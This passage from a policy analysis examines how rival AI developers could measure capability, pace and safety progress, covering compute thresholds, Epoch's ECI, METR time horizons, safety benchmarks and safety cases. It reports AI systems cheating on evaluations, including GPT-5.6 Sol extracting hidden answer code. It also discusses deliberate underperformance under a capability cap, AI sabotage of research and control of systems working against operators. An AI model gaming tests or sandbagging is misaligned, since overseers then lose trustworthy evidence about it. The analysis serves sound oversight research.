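In both models, each side chooses its precautions once. Nobody can promise restraint, catch a rival breaking a promise or respond to the breach, so information can affect only that one choice. Fudenberg and Koh make this point about Armstrong and colleagues' model, where questions of observing a rival and coordinating over time do not arise. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work and leave the case where agreements are possible to future research. They note that in that case, information can let states base their conduct on each other's, which sometimes benefits both.

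In the single-choice models, rivals learn the size of the gap between them, and a narrow gap gives both a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, rivals instead learn about a danger they share, and learning that it is high can give both a reason to slow down.

Evenly matched rivals are the most dangerous in a race where each chooses once how careful to be and the winner takes the whole prize, because being slightly less careful can be enough to win. In the pacing model, which has no finishing line, two evenly matched firms can instead keep each other at the safety level.

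Which description fits real developers depends largely on whether rivals have time to respond to a sprint. If a developer needs two years to turn a small lead into a lasting advantage and its rivals can see the attempt within a month, they can respond before it succeeds. If it needs only three weeks, it may succeed before they notice, so its decision to sprint is effectively a single choice. Knowing that a rival is close then does the harm that Armstrong and colleagues describe, even if the same rivals have cooperated for years.

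Knowing the size of the gap between rivals can also help them reach a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses pacts in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the size of the gap determines whether such a pact can prevent a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that could use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the lagging state is not very capable, or the rivalry is only moderately hostile, that state holds back unless it catches up. A measure that revealed the gap could help negotiators find these cases, but publishing the figures before anyone had a bargain to offer would be risky.

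### Whether public benchmarks speed developers up

Critics argue that public benchmarks can speed up the race because rankings give developers a target and a contest to win, and high scores help them attract investment. A good test also shows developers where their systems fail, which helps them improve those systems. If testers publish their methods in detail, competitors may learn which research approaches work.

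The evidence that knowing a rival's progress speeds up a race is mostly indirect. The response to Sputnik suggests that a public demonstration can change a government's priorities, but few test scores affect the public the way Sputnik did. Researchers do work on the problems in benchmarks, but they might have put the same effort into other problems. Showing that benchmarks speed up the whole field would require estimating what developers would have done without them, which is difficult because many other things affect progress.

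Defenders of public testing reply that developers already know their own systems far better than outsiders do, so publishing results tells governments and the public more than it tells developers. Developers already trying to grow as fast as they can are also short of chips and trained staff, and more enthusiasm won't immediately get them more of either.

Competitors may also find improvements without help from testers. Within about two months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, several people had independently discovered the technique of having it write out its reasoning step by step, although the technique took longer to spread.

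Not measuring is also risky, because a developer that underestimates its system may protect it too weakly against theft or rely on precautions that the system can get around. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that triggers based on capability depend on accurate evaluations.

Some critics doubt that anyone with power will act on a benchmark. They think policy will change only after a visible accident or an obvious leap in ability. If they are right, publishing results would speed up the race and bring few benefits. This doubt is a good reason to establish a duty to act on a measure before publishing its results. It is a weaker reason to stop measuring, since developers would still test their own systems in private.

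### What to disclose, and to whom

A shared measure could warn everyone of a common danger without ranking developers. A testing body might announce how far the frontier has passed the safety level without naming the leader or listing the other developers. However, if there are only two developers and the body publishes the frontier's exact capability, the one that is behind can subtract its own score to work out the gap. A dangerous capability may also be valuable, so a government that learns that an AI system can now break into well-defended computers may want one of its own.

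Reporting in broad bands would make the gap harder to work out. If the bands are half a unit wide, then B, with a capability of 1.4, learns only that A is between 1.5 and 2.0. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information about capability as a possible refinement of their model but do not analyse it, so their results can't be used to choose a band width. Bands that are too wide would hide cheating, because a developer could race within one without changing its reported level. The formulas in Fudenberg and Koh's worked example imply that, at a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm gains from cheating if it can build a lead of about 0.3 before its rival reacts, so half-unit bands could be too wide in that case.

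Developers could instead give exact scores to a third party that both sides trust. It would keep the scores secret and announce only when the frontier had reached a trigger or a developer had broken its promise. Rivals could then respond to a breach without knowing the gap between them the rest of the time. It would be hard to find a body that competing states would both trust with their scores, since each would like to steal the other's.

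The third party would also need fixed rules about when to report. Otherwise it might reassure rivals whenever the gap was wide and say nothing when it was narrow. The rivals would soon learn that silence meant a narrow gap, and silence would then alarm them as much as the published figures would.

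## Measures of capability and of the pace of development

A trusted third party would still need a useful measure to report, and four criteria help in choosing one. The measure should track what matters to the rivals, whether that is the danger at the frontier or the speed at which the frontier moves. Its error should be smaller than the change that would make someone act. It should remain useful over time, which most benchmarks do not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that systems tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. Finally, rivals should be able to accept the measure, even though each may want to distort the result or keep the underlying facts secret.

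### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, explains that it appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training, others can verify it afterwards, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as a hard task. The European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold, as did an American executive order that President Trump later revoked.

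Compute is an input, however, and abilities can appear suddenly as it increases. GPT-3 models could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for a near miss. But near misses are often useless in practice too, so a dangerous ability could still appear at a level of compute that nobody had predicted.

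Efficiency gains weaken the measure further. The article cites estimates that better algorithms add as much every nine months as doubling training compute would. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a sixteenth as many in three years. A fixed limit on compute therefore allows more capable systems every year. To hold capability steady, rivals would have to halve the limit every nine months and agree on that rate in advance.

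A frozen limit on training compute would still slow developers down. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and algorithmic efficiency that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together they give growth of between 10-fold and 13-fold a year. If rivals stopped the growth in compute and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, progress, counted in doublings, would continue at a little under two-fifths of its former speed. This figure is rough because a freeze could also change the rate at which efficiency improves. It might slow, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms, or it might rise if developers put more effort into efficiency because they had no other way forward.

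No agreed standard exists for counting training compute, so the count is less objective than it looks. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The European rules also include work such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Two developers could therefore build identical systems and report different totals. Many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, so a shared measure would also require rivals to give up a commercial secret. Compute is still useful for picking out systems that deserve a closer look, as the article recommends.

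### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures results. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

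1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and another 160, both with a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 164 should score 99% and 69%. The easier benchmark barely separates strong models, but the harder one still does, and the ECI places results from both on the same scale. The ECI can therefore remain useful after individual benchmarks become too easy, as long as someone keeps writing harder ones.

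According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September.

These scores are less exact than they look. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the central estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all fall inside it, so these figures don't show which of the four is the most capable. This uncertainty may even be useful, since rivals can hurry when they see that the gap between them is narrow. Larger gaps are clearer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a little over four months behind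 Fable 5 at the current pace, although their intervals just overlap.

The error also varies between models. For Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8, a range equal to more than a year of frontier progress. If sparse or inconsistent results cause such wide intervals, a developer could keep its position uncertain by allowing little testing.

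Scores can also change after publication. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep those two scores fixed as new benchmarks are added, but all other scores can change. One Epoch table gives GPT-5 nano 138.8 points at its high setting, and another lists GPT-5 nano at 141.1. The tables may have different dates or treat a model's settings differently. The gap between the two scores equals two months of progress, so an agreement would have to specify which edition of the index counts and which settings testers use.

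Rivals might accept the ECI more readily than most measures because its code is public and no developer runs it. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and members of its safety team helped write it, but Epoch owns the index. The choice of benchmarks would probably cause more disagreement, since each side would want its own strengths to count. Epoch has discussed letting users choose their own subset of benchmarks, which would show how much a ranking depends on that choice. Two models that both score 160 could also differ widely in a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers.

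### What a cap in ECI points means in months

Suppose that in June 2026, when Fable 5 led at 162.5, rivals had agreed to build nothing above 169.5. The cap would have been seven points above the frontier, or six months of progress at 14 points a year.

The error in Fable 5's score considerably changes the estimated time to the cap. The table gives the time if Fable 5's true capability is at either end of its interval, and shows how the time changes if progress becomes twice as fast.

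| Fable 5's true capability | Points left | Months at 14 points a year | Months at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159.3 (low end) | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 162.5 (central estimate) | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 165.8 (high end) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

A government that wanted six months to prepare could therefore get three, or nearly nine, without any change in the pace.

The next model's score would also be uncertain, perhaps by 3.2 points either way, as for Fable 5. Under a strict rule, a developer would have to stop once its model might be above the cap, at a score of 166.3. Under a lenient rule, it would have to stop only once its model was almost certainly above the cap, at 172.7. The difference between these scores represents five and a half months of progress, nearly as much as the cap itself allows. Astra, which scored 167 three months after Fable 5, would have broken the strict rule but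 been well within the lenient one. The negotiators would have to choose a rule before any developer had a model to defend.

Rivals could instead limit the speed of progress, say to 7 points a year. To check compliance, they would have to compare two scores, both subject to error. If the errors are independent, the measured gain is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. A developer that continued at 14 points a year would take nearly eight months to exceed the limit by that much. Measurement error would therefore delay detection even if every score were published on the day of the test. Errors that affect both scores equally would cancel, which would shorten the delay, while long gaps between new models would lengthen it.

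### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an evaluation organisation, measures AI capability by time horizon, which is easier to picture than measures in months or points. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI system then attempts each of about 230 tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation. If a task takes people a time t, the chance that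 the system succeeds is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is one-half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only about 1 hour 10 minutes if β is 0.6.

Both figures refer to the time tasks take people, not the time a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a system has an even chance of solving every two-hour task. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

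Which success rate rivals should use depends on what worries them. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a system that succeeds half the time, so the 50% time horizon suits that danger better. The 80% horizon is more relevant to automation, because a company that hands its research over to AI needs reliability. However, METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve, and its note on the method's limits warns that better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% figure (METR, 2026).

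The time-horizon measure covers a narrow part of what AI can do. Most of the tasks involve software or research, and all are defined well enough for automatic scoring. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a system to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Why time horizons are losing precision

The error bars on METR's time horizons have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. METR (2026) estimates that these horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 131 days measured since 2023. A factor of two therefore corresponds to three to four months of progress in either direction, slightly more than the ECI's error for Fable 5.

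Some of the error comes from the human times. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Probably 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 10 hours could actually take 3.

The choice of tasks matters more. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected some of the existing ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither system had changed. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the first models to approach the limit of what the collection can measure, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on those that METR keeps private. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model's horizon is longer with them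 included because several are optimisation problems of a kind it is good at.

The fitted curve can also mislead. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A system that does better on easy tasks and equally well on hard ones can get a lower reading because the curve becomes steeper. In March 2026, METR fixed a separate modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a quarter. Good researchers make corrections like this, but a rival that had stopped development because of the old figure might not see it as good research.

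GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, shows how wide the range can become. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
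|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

If an agreement had required a pause at 40 hours, whether OpenAI had to stop would have depended entirely on the scoring rule. Neither extreme is obviously right, because a stolen answer does not show whether the system could have done the work. METR does not treat any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-run trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Sol's ECI score of 161.1, slightly below Fable 5's, supports this judgement.

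METR's evaluation of Sol also raises the question of whether rivals would accept the results. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR cautions readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. A competitor would want stronger terms than these, and a foreign government even more so.

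A developer could also train its models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took one to four hours, the range the leading models had reached in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could raise its measured time horizon by training its models on those topics, perhaps without intending to. A developer under a capability cap would have the opposite incentive, to make its system fail on purpose.

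METR's collection of tasks is close to the limit of what it can measure. It has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The last model METR added to its public chart, in May 2026, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the enlarged collection nearly saturated. The remedy is to write longer tasks, but that requires timing people on work that takes weeks.

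Related measures reach their limits just as quickly. Researchers on the Think Fast project measured time horizons for models answering without writing out their reasoning, and their median forecast was that these horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, two years ahead of that forecast. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 benchmarks, which weakened the curve fit.

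### When the test set-up decides the score

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that passes it the questions, manages its memory and runs its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether players can work out unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

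Both figures are valid, but for different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, because it removes differences in the surrounding software. The higher score is more relevant to danger, since OpenAI and its customers can use the better software outside the test. An agreement that set a trigger at 80% would therefore have to specify the harness. The foundation's Greg Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, called Astra "a meaningful step change", and either figure supports that description, since the best score in March 2026 had been below 1%.

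That rise is also a reason to doubt that a benchmark on which every current system does badly would make a good trigger. Such a benchmark gives no warning if scores go from near zero to near perfect within six months.

Sometimes the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI systems can fix real problems in published software, and for some time developers competed to top it. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, just over a quarter of the total, that models often failed. The news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything correctly could have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading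 models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. These two errors do not reliably cancel out, and nobody can correct a published score without knowing the size of each.

OpenAI, which audited the benchmark and presented evidence that it was flawed, was also competing on it. Epoch AI, which has no model of its own to promote, later rated the benchmark as flawed too. An agreement between rivals would need an evaluator with no competing model to decide when to retire a test.

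### Measuring how far AI has automated AI research

Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show a change in the pace of development only after it has produced new models. The change most likely to matter is a rise in the share of AI research and development done by AI systems, because better systems could then speed up the development of still better ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track this automation and its effects. The table lists them, with the parties that could collect each figure and the paper's rating of how sensitive it would be.

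| Metric | Who could collect it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | companies, outside testers | low |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | companies, outside researchers | low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage by AI that a company's checks catch | companies | low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage | companies, outside testers | low to moderate |
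| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result | companies, outside researchers | low to moderate |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | companies, with outside survey designers | low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | companies, reporting to governments in confidence | high |
| How researchers spend their time | companies, with outside tracking software | low to moderate |
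| Defects in AI-generated work | companies | moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | companies, reporting to governments in confidence | moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | companies; outsiders can estimate the number | moderate to high |
| How companies divide their compute between uses | companies, reporting to governments; outsiders can estimate it | high |
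| Compute's share of research spending | companies, reporting to governments in confidence | moderate |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | companies | moderate to high |

Companies would have to report most of these measures themselves. Outsiders can test released models and roughly estimate staff numbers and compute, but they cannot see how researchers spend their time. Companies would also most want to keep secret the figures that reveal the most about their strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals, which would not reveal which company was ahead.

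No single metric is enough, because each can change for unrelated reasons. Compute's share of research spending should rise as AI systems replace staff, but it also rises when a company pays for a larger training run or when chips become more expensive. The number of researchers should eventually fall, but it may rise first, because AI tools can make each researcher more valuable as long as some steps still need a person. Several metrics changing together would be stronger evidence, for instance if researchers spent less time writing code and more time reviewing AI's work while the company moved compute from serving customers to running its own AI agents.

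Companies' reports of their own development speed can be wrong even when everyone is honest. Staff may overestimate how much a new tool helps them, or underestimate it once they are used to it. Companies could also measure speed differently. A company that expects regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated, while one looking for investors may prefer to overstate it.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the method stayed the same, the direction of the change is probably informative, but the level is much harder to interpret. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic had put Claude's share of the code it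 merged in May at more than 80%. Both figures could be accurate, but a rival who heard only one would get a very different idea of how automated the company was depending on which one they heard.

### Testing for a twofold acceleration

A simpler approach is to measure whether progress has sped up, without examining how companies work. Chan and colleagues cite the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing AI risks, which concerns compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Such a test would appeal to rivals because it needs no access to anyone's payroll or chat logs. They could apply it to any measure with a long enough history, and require the faster pace to last so that one impressive release would not trigger it.

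The measured speedup in AI time horizons depends on which tasks are used. On METR's original tasks, horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 109 days since 2024, which is 1.8 times as fast. On the revised tasks, they have doubled every 89 days since 2024, or 2.2 times as fast as the long-run trend. A test for a twofold speedup would therefore be met only on the revised tasks.

By the same calculation as for the speed limit, a doubling in the pace of progress on the ECI, from 14 to 28 points a year, would take about four months to distinguish from the error in two scores. Requiring the faster pace to last would add to the delay. If the pace really had doubled, the frontier would have moved by more than nine points in those four months, which is about eight months' progress at the old rate.

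Measuring a doubling in the pace of progress would not identify its cause either. The rise from 6 ECI points a year to 14 was more than twofold, and it followed the arrival of reasoning models, a change in how developers train their systems. For rivals trying to stop capability from advancing faster than safety, the cause hardly matters, because they have less time whether it is a new training method or automated research. It matters more to anyone trying to predict future progress, since the effect of a one-off improvement in method may fade, while progress from automated research could keep accelerating.

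The metrics for automation are meant to supply this missing information, but most of them record automation that has already happened. They may also be least informative just before the largest change. Chan and colleagues describe a company in which AI does nearly all the research, but one task still done by humans, such as setting the overall direction, limits the pace. The metrics would show a high level of automation and an ordinary pace. If AI then took over that task, the measured level of automation would barely change, but the pace could rise dramatically.

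## Measures of progress in safety

Rivals need a measure of safety as well as capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms slow down when the frontier reaches the safety level, so someone has to measure both.

Rivals may also find progress in safety easier to share than progress in capability. A developer that reveals a new capability gives its competitors a target and perhaps a method. If it reveals how to stop AI systems from obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page, its competitors can protect their own systems and the developer loses little. Since one developer's disaster could hurt all of them, each can benefit from another's progress in safety. But some safety methods are also commercial secrets, because customers will pay for a more reliable system. A developer that feels safer may also speed up.

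### What a safety measure would have to track

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk. In this model, an actor's safety range is the capability level it can develop or deploy safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. The actor is safe as long as its safety range is above its capability frontier.

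The safety range is a level of capability, so it needs to be measured in the same units as capability. Suppose researchers could show that existing methods can handle systems up to 160 points on the ECI. A developer at 157 could advance three more points before passing that limit, which would take about two and a half months at the recent pace. A finding that its model refuses 97% of harmful requests doesn't allow this calculation, because the same methods might fail on a slightly more capable model.

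The safety range also depends on more than the model. A company with good security and close monitoring can safely handle a system that a careless company can't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a system that does exactly what its operator wants can still help a malicious operator, and that a state might start a war to stop a rival from getting such a system. Laws and treaties have to deal with these dangers, and they take time to put in place. A full measure of progress in safety would therefore have to cover institutions as well as technical methods.

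Racing can lower measures of safety progress. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them, so they finish less safety work before the next level. An estimate of future safety made while rivals were pacing themselves could be too optimistic once they started to race.

Measuring safety is also harder because it requires evidence that something doesn't happen. Solving a hard problem once shows that a system can do it, but a system that behaves well in a test may still fail elsewhere. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

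People must also decide what counts as harm and how much of it to accept. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that testers may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, only because GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon.

### What safety benchmarks have turned out to measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from capability. The researchers combined results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark here, a higher score means safer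 behaviour.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
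| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The first four safety benchmarks in the table were therefore close to being capability tests. Ren and colleagues found this for around half of the safety benchmarks they studied. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

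Safetywashing, or presenting capability gains as safety progress, would be especially harmful in an agreement between rivals. If the rivals had used TruthfulQA to track safety, the score would have risen whenever someone trained a stronger model, and racing would have appeared to improve safety.

The weapons benchmark has the opposite problem, because it ranks models in nearly the reverse order of capability. More capable models know more that could help an attacker. The benchmark therefore gives useful warning of danger, but it adds little to a capability measure unless developers start removing the dangerous knowledge. The jailbreak tests were more informative because their results depended less on capability.

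These figures are out of date, because the models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind current systems, and developers have since changed how they train models for safety. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a safety property isn't real. More capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, in which case ordinary progress will improve that property without help from safety researchers.

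Later work points to another weakness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure. Benchmarks in the same safety group often ranked the models quite differently. This could mean that some are faulty, or that their designers had different but reasonable ideas of, say, bias. Either way, an agreement between two rivals to measure "bias" would settle very little, because the results could depend on which benchmark they used.

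One version of the BBQ bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. Companies can therefore still present gains in capability as progress in safety, a practice called safetywashing that Ren and colleagues warned about two years earlier.

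Tests of AI agents, systems that take actions such as using software, disagree too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and Shang, 2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025, and found that three of them ranked the same 18 models differently. Two benchmarks had seemed to conflict when only seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across all 18 was 0.02. A pattern in so few models can easily be chance, which is a risk for any agreement among a handful of leading developers.

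Benchmarks are more useful for tracking one specific failure. In late 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to score well in 0.8% of its tests, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. Attacks on Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Differences this large are unlikely to be noise, but ranking the models overall would require deciding how much cheating matters compared with obeying an attacker.

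### Grading the developers

Reviewers can grade how companies behave instead of testing models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does this twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The index uses the American grading scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

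| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

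The last column is the most relevant to a race because it covers how companies prepare for catastrophic risks, such as losing control of an AI system. It also has the lowest grades.

The Index can record things that no model test would show. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. The institute had been publishing grades since 2024 to put reputational pressure on companies. That pressure evidently did not preserve the pledges, though nobody knows what the companies would have done without it.

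The Index is too subjective to settle a dispute. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A low grade can also reflect a company not answering the survey, as well as poor practice. Four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral) did not answer, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and Mistral said that the framework did not suit the way it develops models.

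Good conduct is also different from safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs. A company could follow every known good practice and earn an A while building a system that nobody knows how to control.

### Safety cases and incident counts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a company might argue that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and support this with tests in which novices tried and failed. If novices succeed in those tests with the next model, the company needs a new argument, perhaps that its filters block such requests and that thieves can't steal the model and run it without the filters.

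Safety cases come closer than benchmarks to measuring the safety range, because each case holds only up to some level of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that most researchers accept such a limit for AI control, a set of methods for using a system safely even if it may be working against its operators. Rivals could appoint a joint panel to review safety cases, and estimate the safety level from the most capable system whose case the panel had accepted. If that system scored 158 ECI points and the frontier was at 167, developers would be nearly eight months ahead of the last system shown to be safe.

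The panel's estimate would be only as good as the panel's judgment. If a case depends on three claims, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole case has an 86% chance of holding. The claims might also share a flaw that nobody notices. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that safety research done by AI could look convincing and still contain serious errors that both people and AI systems miss. Developers would then be wrongly confident in their safety case, and any rivals who shared it would make the same mistake.

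Incident counts record harm that has actually occurred, which seems to make them more objective, but people have to agree on what counts as an incident. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted another rise in cyber incidents, most of which came with assurances that no attack had taken place. Some were explained as AI overloading a system, or a rushed security fix crashing it. One rival could count these as AI incidents while another left them out.

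The number of reported AI incidents depends partly on how widely people use AI and how hard they look for problems. If incidents double while use quadruples, incidents per use have halved. A developer that investigates its systems thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so an agreement that penalized high counts would discourage honest reporting. A low count is also little evidence that an unprecedented disaster is unlikely.

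### Measuring how well researchers can repair known failures

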